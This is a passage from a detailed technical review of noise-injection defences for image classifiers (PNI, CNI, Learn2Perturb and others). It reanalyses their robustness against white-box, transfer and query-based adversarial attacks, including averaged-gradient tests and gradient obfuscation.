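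Prediction is the larger burden for a classifier in regular use, because the defender must run all the passes for every image, attacked or not. The passes are also hard to run in parallel for a single image. A defender can put 512 noisy copies of the image into one batch, but PNI's code draws weight noise once per batch, so all the copies would be processed with the same noisy weights. If CNI does the same, batching would remove the variation in weight noise across the vote, which supplied over half the gain. Independent weight noise requires 512 separate runs, although each run can process many different images.

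A larger network reaches similar accuracy with much less computation. In a single pass, CNI on WideResNet-28-4 was about as accurate under PGD-10 as the smoothed ResNet-20 was under the shorter PGD-7, and it was three points more accurate on clean images. WideResNet-28-4 has about 20 times as many weights as ResNet-20 and needs roughly 20 times as much computation per pass, compared with 512 times for the vote. Smoothing makes more sense when memory is limited but time is plentiful, or when a defender wants to vary computation from one image to the next.

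### Seven gradients against 512 votes

The attack in the main tables did not average over the noise. Nemcovsky and colleagues label it plain PGD, with seven or ten steps, and describe averaging only for EPGD and SmoothAdv. In the ResNet-20 tests, the defender combined up to 512 passes, while the attacker computed seven gradients, each from a different random version of the network. The attacker could have averaged 73 noise draws at each of the seven steps by computing 511 gradients, about as many as the defender's passes.

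In an appendix, Nemcovsky and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with noise on its input, assuming that the attacker sees the effect of only one draw. They derive that the noise leaves the expected loss under attack unchanged. In their account, it helps by pushing the attacker's change away from the best direction, an effect they compare to random gradient obfuscation. Averaging gradients is designed to remove this kind of protection. The linear classifier is also a poor model of the change in direction, because the gradient of a linear score is the same at every point, so noise on the input can't turn it.

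A supplementary experiment tested averaged gradients on the CNI ResNet-20, with σ = 0.24 and votes of 1, 8 or 512 passes. EPGD and SmoothAdv averaged eight draws per step. When the attacks computed few gradients in total, plain PGD did the most damage. With more gradients, EPGD and PGD reduced the network's accuracy to the same level when it did not use voting. EPGD needed about an eighth as many steps as PGD to do comparable damage, but each step required eight times as many gradients. The November 2019 version of the paper had called the averaged attacks more effective than PGD, which is true per step but not per gradient.

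Voting still raised accuracy under all three attacks, which is the best evidence from Nemcovsky and colleagues that part of its benefit is real. But eight draws are few compared with the 512 used in the vote, and the experiment stopped at about 200 gradients per image, or 25 EPGD steps. Accuracy also fell as the attacks grew longer.

The 55.92% and 60.54% are therefore upper limits, and probably looser than the single-pass figures for CNI. Voting averages out the randomness in the defender's answer but not in the attacker's gradients, so part of the measured gain may come from this mismatch. The higher clean accuracy is more reliable because it does not depend on the attack. The 60.54% is the least certain figure, because the experiment with averaged gradients did not include the network trained with 56 steps.

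## Black-box experiments

Noise in the target disturbs the estimates in a query attack but not the gradients in a transfer attack, which come from another network. On ResNet-20, PNI and CNI did much better than plain adversarial training against query attacks, but worse against transferred examples.

### Transfer attacks

Zheltonozhskii and colleagues trained a second CNI network, crafted PGD examples against it and used them to attack the network they were testing. The clean accuracies below come from their main ResNet-20 comparison.

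| Method | Clean accuracy | Under transferred PGD | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.84% | 58.8% | 25.0 |
| PNI | 82.84% | 54.6% | 28.2 |
| CNI | 78.48% | 54.1% | 24.4 |

CNI's low score mostly reflects its low clean accuracy, since it lost slightly fewer points than adversarial training did, while PNI lost the most. The test may have been harder for the noisy networks, because adversarial examples tend to transfer better between networks trained in the same way. It is unclear whether Zheltonozhskii and colleagues used the CNI source for all three rows.

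Nemcovsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on smoothed CNI, with slight input noise (σ = 0.02). Accuracy was 58.0% with what appear to be four passes per vote and 58.5% with eight. When they also smoothed the source network while crafting the examples, accuracy rose to 59.4% and 60.2%. Neither group gives the radius or the number of PGD steps for its transfer test, so the rise from 54.1% can't confidently be credited to voting. If the settings match, voting brought CNI level with plain adversarial training, which is unsurprising given how much voting helps CNI on clean images.

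Nemcovsky and colleagues treat their black-box result with an unsmoothed source model as evidence that their defence does not rely on gradient obfuscation. This evidence is weak, because the black-box attack does less damage than white-box PGD and so can't show whether the white-box gradients were misleading.

Rakin and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks, one with plain adversarial training and one with PNI, and attacked each with adversarial examples generated from the other. They tried three locations for the noise, and accuracy under attack was between 74.7% and 75.9% for all three, in both directions. They inferred that PNI does not reduce the strength of the attack.

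This does not follow. Let a be the accuracy of one noise-free network against examples crafted on another. If noise makes the PNI network more robust by r points, its accuracy against examples from the plain network is a + r. If noise also weakens the examples crafted on the PNI network by w points, the plain network's accuracy against them is a + w. Equal results show only that r = w. If w is zero, as Rakin and colleagues believe, then r is zero too, and PNI adds no protection against transfer. They do not report a test between two noise-free networks, which would have measured a.

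### How query attacks work without gradients

An attacker who sees the class scores can measure the margin J, the score of the correct class minus that of its best rival. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, write the basic gradient estimate as

g = ( J(x + μu) − J(x) ) / μ · u

where u is a random direction and μ is the size of the probe. Averaged over many directions, g approximates the gradient. ZOO instead probes one pixel value at a time. NAttack maintains a whole distribution of candidate changes. It draws a batch from the distribution, scores each candidate, and shifts the centre towards those that reduced the margin. Square Attack and other random-search methods keep a change if J falls.

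Output noise disproportionately harms such estimates. If each measured J has a random error with standard deviation τ, the difference between two measurements has an error of √2 · τ, and dividing by μ magnifies it. With τ = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, the estimated slope has an error of about 14. If the true slope is 1, the attacker must repeat each pair of queries 200 times and average the results to reduce the error to the size of the slope. White-box attacks such as PGD do not divide by a small probe, so noise that seriously hinders ZOO can have little effect on them.

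In random search, noise makes the attacker keep bad changes and reject good ones. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, show that such mistakes become more likely as the noise grows relative to the effect of the probe. Under their approximations, the probability works out at

P(wrong choice) = (1/π) · arctan(s)

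where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the measured difference divided by that of the true difference. At s = 1 the attacker chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. As s grows, the probability approaches one half, and the search becomes blind.

### ZOO and NAttack results

Rakin and colleagues ran ZOO on 200 random CIFAR-10 test images. All four ResNet-18 networks had adversarial training. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a sample of 200.

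| Location of the noise | ZOO success rate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 80% | ±5.5 |
| Layer outputs | 69.61% | ±6.4 |
| Weights | 57.72% | ±6.8 |
| Weights and layer outputs | 50.00% | ±6.9 |

The drop of 22 points with weight noise is far too large to be due to chance. The drop of 10 points with noise on the layer outputs is only just outside the margin of about eight points for a difference between two such samples. The difference between the last two rows is within its margin. The true margins are probably wider, because 57.72% and 69.61% are not whole numbers of images out of 200. Perhaps Rakin and colleagues used a smaller sample by leaving out images that the network misclassified before the attack.

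They conclude that noise on the activations alone fails to resist ZOO, contrary to claims in earlier work on noise defences. The experiment gives some support for preferring weight noise but doesn't show why it did better. Training may have left more randomness in the scores of the network with weight noise.

Zheltonozhskii and colleagues tested ResNet-20 against NAttack and measured an accuracy of 33.17% for adversarial training, 47.17% for PNI and 48.91% for CNI. Nemcovsky and colleagues reported almost the same single-pass figures and added results for voting, with σ = 0.24 on the input.

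| Method | Passes | ResNet-20 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 33.11% | 43.75% |
| PNI | 1 | 47.17% | 56.25% |
| PNI | 4 | 50.29% | 55.06% |
| PNI | 8 | 50.78% | – |
| CNI | 1 | 48.83% | – |
| CNI | 4 | 50.98% | – |
| CNI | 8 | 51.56% | – |

All the ResNet-20 percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of images out of 1,024, which was probably the sample size. If so, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. PNI's 14-point gain is clear, but CNI's lead of less than two points over PNI could be due to chance. Eight passes added 2.7 points for CNI and 3.6 for PNI, which is also within the larger margin for a difference between two figures. On the wider network, four passes did slightly worse than one.

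Neither group reports letting the attacker repeat queries to average out the noise.

### Noise without adversarial training

Later experiments tested how well randomness alone protects against query attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) found that adding a little noise to each incoming image neutralised most of these attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied the same idea and argue that such claims are exaggerated, because an attacker can use a larger probe. The protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the probe. When both were 0.01, the NES attack, which estimates gradients with natural evolution strategies, almost always succeeded on CIFAR-10.

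A probe can be too large, because the estimate then describes a wider area instead of the slope at the image. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Qin and colleagues also tested PNI independently. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 (about 13/255) and make up to 10,000 queries per image. It could also tune the probe and repeat each query five or ten times. The table gives the share of attacks that failed on a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10. Bandit is a gradient-estimating attack that reuses information from earlier steps.

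| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Random input noise | 93.60% | 5.0% | 47.8% | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 80.7% | 62.3% | 49.9% |
| PNI | 87.20% | 72.5% | 82.4% | 61.2% |
| Adversarial training with random input noise | 87.40% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 73.0% |

PNI did better than adversarial training against five of seven attacks and worse against the other two. The adversarially trained network came from another group, so the noise is not the only difference. Adding noise of a fixed strength to that network's input, with no further training, beat PNI against all seven attacks at about the same clean accuracy. A defender worried only about query-based attacks therefore has little reason to train the noise.

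Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the hidden layers of an already trained network, a method they call randomised feature defence. They also combined it with adversarial training on ResNet-20, the network used in most PNI and CNI experiments. Under the Square attack with 1,000 queries per image, accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with noise alone and 77.8% with both.

### Repeating queries

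An attacker who sends the same image M times and averages the outputs reduces the noise by a factor of √M, so halving the noise takes four times as many queries. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with noise added to its hidden layers.

| Repeats of each query | Total queries allowed | Accuracy under Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 54.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 37.3% |
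| 10 | 10,000 | 21.1% |

In a nearly identical test without repeats, accuracy was still 52.8% after 10,000 queries. Extra queries helped the attacker mainly when used for averaging. Repeating each query ten times cut accuracy by 17 points even within the original budget, although it left only a tenth as many search steps. The defence still gave some protection, since the Square attack reduced the same kind of network without noise to 0.1% accuracy.

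Averaging over repeated queries does not always make an attack more efficient. Against the random noise defence on CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues gave NES ten repeats and ten times the query budget. Its failure rate fell from 48.4% to 34.2%, but the average successful attack needed 5,763 queries instead of 1,448. On ImageNet, with the budget fixed at 10,000 queries, repeats made NES slightly less successful because they left it too few steps. For Square on CIFAR-10, also with a fixed budget, ten repeats lowered the failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% and the average number of queries per successful attack from 380 to 223.

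Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect on their defence, based on a theorem in which the bound on the attacker's remaining error does not shrink to zero as M grows. But this is an upper bound, so the actual error can be much smaller. With enough repeats, the attacker can estimate the network's average output as precisely as needed, and that average is a fixed, noise-free function.

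Another objection is that voting averages out the noise for the attacker. If the service returns mean probabilities over eight passes, the noise in each response falls by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and the defender does the extra computation. The small gains under NAttack do not contradict this objection, because voting may still help by making the classifier more accurate.

### A higher price or real robustness

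Nguyen and colleagues assume in their analysis that small noise leaves the network's average prediction unchanged, and they count an attack as successful if the average prediction is wrong. They note that every adversarial example for the original network is then also one for the noisy network. On these assumptions, the increase from 32.5% to 77.8% on ResNet-20 comes entirely from the noise making adversarial examples harder to find.

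Dashtbani and colleagues propose random logit scaling, which multiplies the class scores by a random factor before converting them to probabilities. This never changes the predicted label, whether the image is clean or adversarial. They nevertheless report that it improves robustness against the Square attack by up to 80%. They acknowledge that the method does nothing against attacks that use only the labels, and claim that it makes averaging attacks significantly less efficient.

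Researchers still disagree about whether randomness is the best way to make black-box attacks harder. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue that determined attackers can always average it out. They propose a deterministic defence that alters the returned probabilities so that the apparent gradient points away from the true one. Dashtbani and colleagues had argued the opposite a few months earlier, after breaking an older deterministic defence with an attack that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck. AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh co-wrote both papers.

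Forcing an attacker to make more queries can be worthwhile. Queries take time, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a long run of similar images may arouse suspicion. A service that charges for queries or limits their number could make an attack impractical. This protection disappears if the attacker obtains the weights, and it does not apply to examples crafted on a substitute network.

Unlike these later defences, PNI and CNI use adversarial training to shape the weights and the noise together, so they could also have gained some real robustness. The gains of 14 to 16 points under NAttack do not establish this, because noise that removes no adversarial examples can produce a gain three times as large under Square. PNI and CNI show no advantage over adversarial training in the transfer results, which noise in the target's scores cannot distort in this way. To separate real robustness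 from the effect of noisy scores, an experimenter could run NAttack with more and more repeats, and enough steps each time, until accuracy stopped falling. Any remaining lead over adversarial training would not depend on noisy scores.

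## White-box tests with more steps and averaged gradients

An attacker who knows the weights can counter noise by taking more steps or by averaging several gradients before each step. The main PNI and CNI tests used PGD without either of these changes.

### A one-pixel model

If raising one pixel's value increases the loss at a true rate of 1, and each gradient the attacker computes for that pixel is 1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2, then each gradient has the right sign with probability Φ(1/2), or 69%. PGD uses only the sign, so a step of 2/255 moves the pixel in the right direction by (0.69 − 0.31) · 2/255 on average, or about 0.77/255. Seven steps move it about 5.4/255 on average, ignoring the limit of 8/255.

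Averaging 16 draws reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.5, and the sign is then right with probability Φ(2), or 98%.

| Draws per step | Right sign | Average progress per step | Steps to reach 8/255 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.77/255 | about 11 | about 11 |
| 16 | 98% | 1.91/255 | about 5 | about 80 |

Without noise, the attacker needs four steps to move a pixel to the limit. With noise, taking extra steps gets it there with less computation than averaging gradients, but the pixel doesn't stay there, because every wrong sign moves it back by 2/255. Its long-run average position is 6.4/255 with single draws, however many steps the attacker takes, and 7.95/255 with 16 draws. Reducing the step size to 0.5/255 raises the single-draw average to 7.6/255, but the pixel then takes about 42 steps to reach the limit.

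In a real network the gradient changes during the attack and the noise differs between pixels, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Still, if noise slows an attack in this way, a noisy network should lose more accuracy than a noise-free one as the attack gets longer. The noisy network's accuracy may also level off before the attack has lowered it as far as it could.

### The case for PNI and CNI

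Rakin and colleagues give two reasons for believing that PNI does not depend on masked gradients. The first is that PNI shows none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. FGSM did less damage than PGD, and transferred examples did less damage than white-box ones. On ResNet-18, a larger radius made PGD-7 more successful, and accuracy eventually reached 0%, which rules out two more signs. They report no experiment for the last sign, which concerns random sampling, but argue that it matters only when gradient attacks fail, and PGD succeeded at larger radii.

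The one-pixel model would also pass most of this test, although its noise only slows the attacker down. A single FGSM step of 8/255 moves the pixel by 3.1/255 on average, while seven PGD steps with projection move it by about 4.4/255. A larger radius lets the attacker move the pixel further, and with no limit it can move any distance. The warning signs detect useless gradients well, but noise can make gradients inaccurate while leaving them usable.

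Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is also a poor test for random networks, because noise can disrupt black-box attacks too. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* describes this problem for the Boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and walks randomly along the edge of the correct class. Against noisy networks, only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began.

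The second reason is a test with up to 100 PGD steps on ResNet-18. PNI's accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training up to 100. Rakin and colleagues argue that more steps would eventually break PNI if it depended on inaccurate single-draw gradients. This does not follow, because PGD with single draws and a fixed step size can level off short of the limit, as the pixel does at 6.4/255.

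Zheltonozhskii and colleagues plotted a similar curve for CNI. Its accuracy fell from about 49% at seven steps to about 33% at large step counts. In a separate test, they increased the radius, and at 24/255 the network did worse than guessing. They conclude that noise injection makes networks more robust rather than merely obfuscating gradients.

The curves don't establish this. Accuracy below chance at 24/255 shows that the attacker's gradients contain useful information, but not that they are accurate enough to find most of the adversarial examples within 8/255. The step curve doesn't include plain adversarial training for comparison, so it is unclear how much of CNI's 9.7-point lead at seven steps remained after more steps. The noise-free network of Mądry and colleagues lost about four points between 7 and 20 steps. If a ResNet-20 with plain adversarial training dropped by the same amount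 from 39.14%, it would score about 35%, slightly above CNI. The networks and step counts differ, so this shows only that the lead may have disappeared.

### Switching the noise off

Rakin and colleagues also tested their PNI networks with the noise switched off. On ResNet-20, accuracy under PGD-7 fell from 45.94% to 31.45%, well below the 39.14% of plain adversarial training. The table compares plain adversarial training with noise-free PNI on all seven networks. It lists 31.6% for noise-free PNI on ResNet-20, a slightly different figure that the same paper reports elsewhere.

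| Network | Clean, plain | Clean, PNI without noise | PGD-7, plain | PGD-7, PNI without noise | Difference under PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 83.8% | 85.5% | 39.1% | 31.6% | −7.5 |
| ResNet-32 | 85.6% | 86.4% | 42.1% | 35.3% | −6.8 |
| ResNet-44 | 85.9% | 86.0% | 40.8% | 39.6% | −1.2 |
| ResNet-56 | 86.5% | 87.3% | 40.1% | 41.6% | +1.5 |
| ResNet-20, 1.5× width | 85.8% | 87.0% | 42.0% | 38.4% | −3.6 |
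| ResNet-20, 2× width | 86.3% | 86.8% | 43.1% | 39.1% | −4.0 |
| ResNet-20, 4× width | 87.5% | 88.1% | 46.1% | 43.8% | −2.3 |

The five ResNet-20 networks with noise in other places scored between 33.2% and 34.9% without it, also below plain adversarial training.

Rakin and colleagues believe that the noise regularises training, discouraging the network from fitting details of the training set. If this produced more robust weights, a network trained with noise should beat plain adversarial training even when tested without it. Only ResNet-56 did, by 1.5 points, about a quarter of PNI's 6.2-point gain on that network. Regularisation may have helped there, since the plain ResNet-56 shows signs of overfitting.

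If PNI's gain came from masked gradients, it should disappear without noise. The network might even do worse than one trained with plain adversarial training, because the attack that built its training examples also used noisy gradients and so produced weaker examples. Without noise, every PNI network was more accurate on clean images than its plain counterpart, and all but ResNet-56 were less robust, which is typically what weaker adversarial training produces.

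The test doesn't settle the question, because a defender would use PNI with the noise on. Noise can make a network less sensitive to small changes, so the noisy network may be more robust than the same weights without noise. To test this, the attacker has to leave the noise on and average the gradients over noise samples.

### PNI under averaged gradients

Popovic and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on 100 of the classes, and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on all 1,000. Each network had a baseline with the same adversarial training but no noise. The attack was PGD-10 with five random restarts, at the radius used in training. They averaged gradients over 25 draws per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The table shows seven of their 16 PNI networks.

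| Network and radius | Location of the noise | Clean, baseline | Clean, PNI | PGD-10, baseline | PGD-10, PNI | Averaged PGD-10, PNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | Weights, one α per layer | 82.90% | 83.16% | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | Layer outputs, one α per layer | 82.90% | 85.06% | 65.44% | 66.74% | 59.04% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | Weights, one α per layer | 78.12% | 82.02% | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
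| ResNet-50, 4/255 | Weights, one α per weight | 78.12% | 79.76% | 50.94% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | Layer outputs, one α per layer | 78.12% | 82.08% | 50.94% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | Some weights, one α per layer | 71.61% | 73.50% | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | Some weights, one α per layer | 65.04% | 68.77% | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

All 16 PNI networks were more accurate than their baselines under plain PGD but less accurate under averaged gradients. The deficit was 2.7 to 8.3 points for ResNet-50 and 1.1 to 1.7 for DeiT-S, which had noise in only some of its layers. Default PNI at 4/255 went from 9.7 points above its baseline under plain PGD to 6.4 below it under averaged gradients. All 16 networks were also more accurate than their baselines on clean images, so they resemble Rakin and colleagues' networks without noise, which were better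 on clean images but less robust.

Seven of the 16 still beat their baselines when the attacker averaged the gradients for a single FGSM step. PGD is the stronger attack, so these results don't show that PNI works as a defence, but they do show that the attacker needs several steps as well as averaged gradients.

Popovic and colleagues conclude that PNI's improvement comes mostly from obfuscated gradients. They treat PNI as a counterexample to the checklist because Rakin and colleagues reported that it shows none of the warning signs. They did not repeat the full check on their ImageNet networks. They recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack to the checklist but note that even this may miss some cases.

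Averaging gradients would not help against the baseline, whose gradients are already exact. This answers a possible objection that the attack computed 1,250 gradients per image on a noisy ResNet-50, compared with 50 on the baseline.

The restarts are a better reason for caution, because random errors add up if an image counts as misclassified when any of five attempts succeeds on a single noisy pass. An image that the network gets right on 90% of passes would be classified correctly on all five attempts only 59% of the time. Popovic and colleagues do not say how they allowed for this. These errors could account for part of PNI's deficit, but they can't easily explain the drop from plain to averaged PGD, since both attacks used five restarts.

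Their experiment also used larger images than the original ones, radii of 2/255 and 4/255 instead of 8/255, and a form of adversarial training that needs less compute. It is strong evidence that PNI's whole measured gain can come from masked gradients, but it doesn't show how much of the 6.8-point gain on CIFAR-10 would remain under these tests.

### A re-test on CIFAR-10

*Analysis of Random Perturbations* is closer to the original setting. It uses the original PNI recipe to train ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. It attacks the noisy networks with averaged gradients, using PGD with up to 1,000 steps and C&W with 200, and compares PNI with adversarial training, with RobustNet and with a combination of the two. RobustNet is the paper's name for Liu and colleagues' random self-ensemble, which uses hand-set noise.

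Under PGD, both PNI and plain adversarial training beat RobustNet trained without adversarial examples. The paper's text ranks PNI against plain adversarial training only under C&W, where the two performed equally well at most distortion levels and PNI was slightly better on heavily distorted images. RobustNet with adversarial training did better than PNI in most cases, under both attacks and on both datasets.

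The experimenters separately measured how averaging affected RobustNet without adversarial training. Averaging ten draws per step lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and more draws had little further effect. They conclude that RobustNet obfuscates gradients by randomising them, but averaging only partly overcomes this. The remaining accuracy could be real robustness, or a different change to the attack, such as smaller steps, may have reduced it further.

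Taken together, the two re-tests give little support for training the strength of noise on the weights.

### When plain steps are enough

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that averaging gradients is often unnecessary. They studied defences that randomly transform the image before an ordinary network classifies it. On a defence that rotates each image by a random angle, they compared ten PGD steps, each averaging gradients over five random draws, with 50 steps of one draw each. Both attacks used 50 gradients and succeeded on every image.

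They then repeated earlier attacks on five published random defences, this time without averaging gradients. The original attacks came from Athalye and colleagues and from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which found that adding randomness to a defence without a principled reason rarely helps. For the defence that resizes and pads images, 200 steps without averaging succeeded as often as the original attack with 30,000 gradients. In the hardest case, the attack without averaging needed 40,000 steps and succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 100,000 gradients and 100% for the original.

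Gao and colleagues explain that a long attack averages the noise across its steps. For three of the five defences, they also used a smaller step size, which is probably important, judging by the one-pixel model. Rakin and colleagues ran 100 steps of an ordinary size, so their test was not the same. Gao and colleagues conclude that averaging helps an attack only when the defence is random enough. PNI on ImageNet seems to be random enough, at least against an attack with only ten steps.

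### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues also argue that random pre-processing protects a network only while the network handles the randomness badly. They prove this for a simple two-class problem in which the input x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 or −1. The undefended classifier outputs the sign of x. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the attacker can shift x by up to ε. The classifier is invariant when the noise no longer affects its output.

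The table applies their formulas with σ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, classifier adjusted to it | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Noise, adjusted, with many votes | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where noise helps and each step towards invariance removes some of the benefit. Accuracy under attack, the measure in the PNI and CNI papers, changes in the opposite direction. Noise lowers it from 69% to 61%, and voting restores it. Noise appears to protect this model only because the noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right in the first place.

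The proof covers random pre-processing, such as noise on the input, but not noise on the weights. Even so, the last two rows resemble CNI's results with voting but no input noise, where accuracy rose but the share of correct answers that survived the attack hardly changed. In slides on this work, Gao describes random pre-processing as unpromising, though it still makes black-box attacks harder.

### What more draws cannot remove

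Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, suggest another reason for PNI's plateau. The attacker calculates a change δ from one set of noise draws, and the network classifies the changed image with another. For a network whose scores are linear in the input, they prove that the attack fails exactly when, for every wrong class,

margin / ( ‖g‖ · cos a ) > ‖δ‖

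The margin is the correct class's lead over the wrong class, g is the gradient of the margin for the noise draws used in classification, and a is the angle between δ and the direction that reduces the margin fastest. If a is 90° or more, the attack can't make the model choose the wrong class.

More attack draws make the angle smaller, but it never reaches zero because the classification draws are still random. Däubener and Fischer conclude that averaging cannot fully remove the advantage of noise. They think this might explain why PNI's accuracy levels off above that of a noise-free network.

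This example extends the one-pixel model to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. Every value has an average gradient of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the attacker moves along the estimated gradient without taking signs. The angle is then about 78° with one attack draw, 66° with 16 and 63° with an unlimited number.

However, the last 63° gives no protection on average, because the noise also makes g longer by a factor of √5, and the product ‖g‖ · cos a averages out to the length of the mean gradient. Däubener and Fischer use this cancellation to explain why the number of passes per prediction should not affect robustness. By the same reasoning, an attacker with unlimited draws reduces the noisy network's average margin as much as if the network always gave its average scores. The noise in a single pass can still produce the right answer for an image whose average scores are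 wrong, or the wrong answer for one whose average scores are right.

Their experiments support the point about passes. They tested six random networks without adversarial training, two of them on CIFAR-10, against a one-step attack that averaged 100 draws. Raising the number of passes per prediction from 1 to 100 changed accuracy under attack by less than one point for five of the networks. The sixth, a small network for Fashion-MNIST, gained 3.3 points under attack and 6.6 on clean images, but its accuracy under attack stayed at 56% of its clean accuracy. As with CNI, averaging passes helped a network whose single passes were unreliable but did not increase the share of correct answers that survived the attack.

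*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that, because a single pass can differ from the average, an attack should count as successful only if it fools the network's average prediction, and the attacker should use enough draws to estimate that average well. Published tests typically use 10 to 30 draws. Popovic and colleagues used 25 for ResNet-50, but Nemcovsky and colleagues used only eight to test smoothed CNI.

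### CNI, smoothing and AutoAttack

Neither re-test includes CNI. Nemcovsky and colleagues found that averaging eight draws per step gave no advantage in long attacks on CNI's single-pass predictions. This fits the pattern Gao and colleagues describe, in which long attacks average out the noise even without averaging several draws at each step. The 33% from a long attack is therefore a better estimate of CNI's robustness than the 49% at seven steps, though it is still an upper limit.

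It is still unclear whether correlated noise is better than independent noise under a strong attack. CNI beat PNI by 2.7 points on ResNet-20 at seven steps, but CNI lost about 16 points in the longer attack. PNI's curve for the longer attack comes from ResNet-18, so it cannot be compared with CNI's. If PGD progresses faster against one kind of noise than the other, that could easily produce or hide a 2.7-point gap.

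Nemcovsky and colleagues limit their claim of a boost from smoothing to "a low number of iterations". If a longer attack made most single passes wrong, voting would hurt the defence. Voting still helped in their eight-draw experiment, which is some evidence that smoothing helps beyond the shortest attacks, but there is no figure for how much it helps against a strong one.

AutoAttack would be a natural next test. Rakin et al., Zheltonozhskii et al. and the two re-tests of PNI do not report results with it. Seven of the nine randomised cases that Croce and Hein examined lost more than ten points under AutoAttack. A loss of that size would remove most or all of PNI's 6.8-point gain on ResNet-20 if plain adversarial training lost only about four points.

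This much computation is feasible. At 2,000 gradients per image, each PGD variant in AutoAttack would use 20 million gradients for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, about an eighth of the roughly 160 million forward and backward passes it took to train CNI's ResNet-20 for 400 epochs.

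## Later noise designs and current results

PNI trains the strength of the noise, and CNI also trains its shape. Later designs differ in the shape they use. The most accurate recent design returns to independent noise of a fixed strength on the image and adds a filter.

### Keeping the noise from shrinking

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, kept the noise independent but changed how it is trained. They tracked PNI's average noise strength on an 18-layer ResNet and found that it fell almost to zero despite the adversarial training. Their own method adds noise to the activations, with a separate strength θ for every value that a block of layers passes on. After 20 epochs without noise, training alternates between two steps:

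1. Gradient descent updates the weights while the noise strengths stay fixed.
2. Gradient descent updates the noise strengths while the weights stay fixed, using the loss L − γ · √θ / τ.

The second term encourages noise by pushing θ upward with strength γ/(2τ√θ), which grows as θ approaches zero. A fixed minimum also keeps θ from reaching zero. τ is meant to be the harmonic series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, with one more term added each epoch, so the upward push slowly weakens. After 330 epochs, τ would be about 6.4.

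The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the third row, only the reward term updates the noise strengths, so they grow regardless of the classification loss.

| Method | ResNet-20, clean | ResNet-20, PGD-7 | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 39.1% | 85.5% | 43.9% |
| PNI | 84.9% | 45.9% | 87.2% | 49.4% |
| Learn2Perturb, reward term only | 81.2% | 50.2% | 82.5% | 53.3% |
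| Learn2Perturb | 83.6% | 51.1% | 85.3% | 56.1% |

Most of the gain over PNI comes from more noise. On ResNet-20, the version that ignores the classification loss achieves 4.3 of the 5.2 points. Learning from the loss mainly restores clean accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues also report results for deeper networks, but the same 54.62% appears for two methods on three networks, so some of those entries are probably mistakes.

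They also ran PGD with gradients averaged over 80 noise draws per step. Learn2Perturb kept 53.3% accuracy and PNI 48.7%, and they concluded that neither relies on masked gradients. But their standard PGD takes only seven steps. In the transfer tests, which used PGD examples crafted on a plain adversarially trained network, Learn2Perturb was less accurate than PNI by 1.5 points on ResNet-20 and 2.4 on ResNet-18. Those gaps are about the same as the gaps in clean accuracy, so Learn2Perturb's white-box advantage over PNI did not carry over to transferred attacks.

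### Noise aligned with the classifier's weights

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, derive the shape of the noise from a bound. They call their method the first defence with learned correlated noise, although the CNI paper had appeared seven months earlier. Their network, WCA-Net, adds noise z with covariance Σ only to the features f(x) that enter the last layer. With two classes, the score is

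h(x) = wᵀ( f(x) + z ) + b

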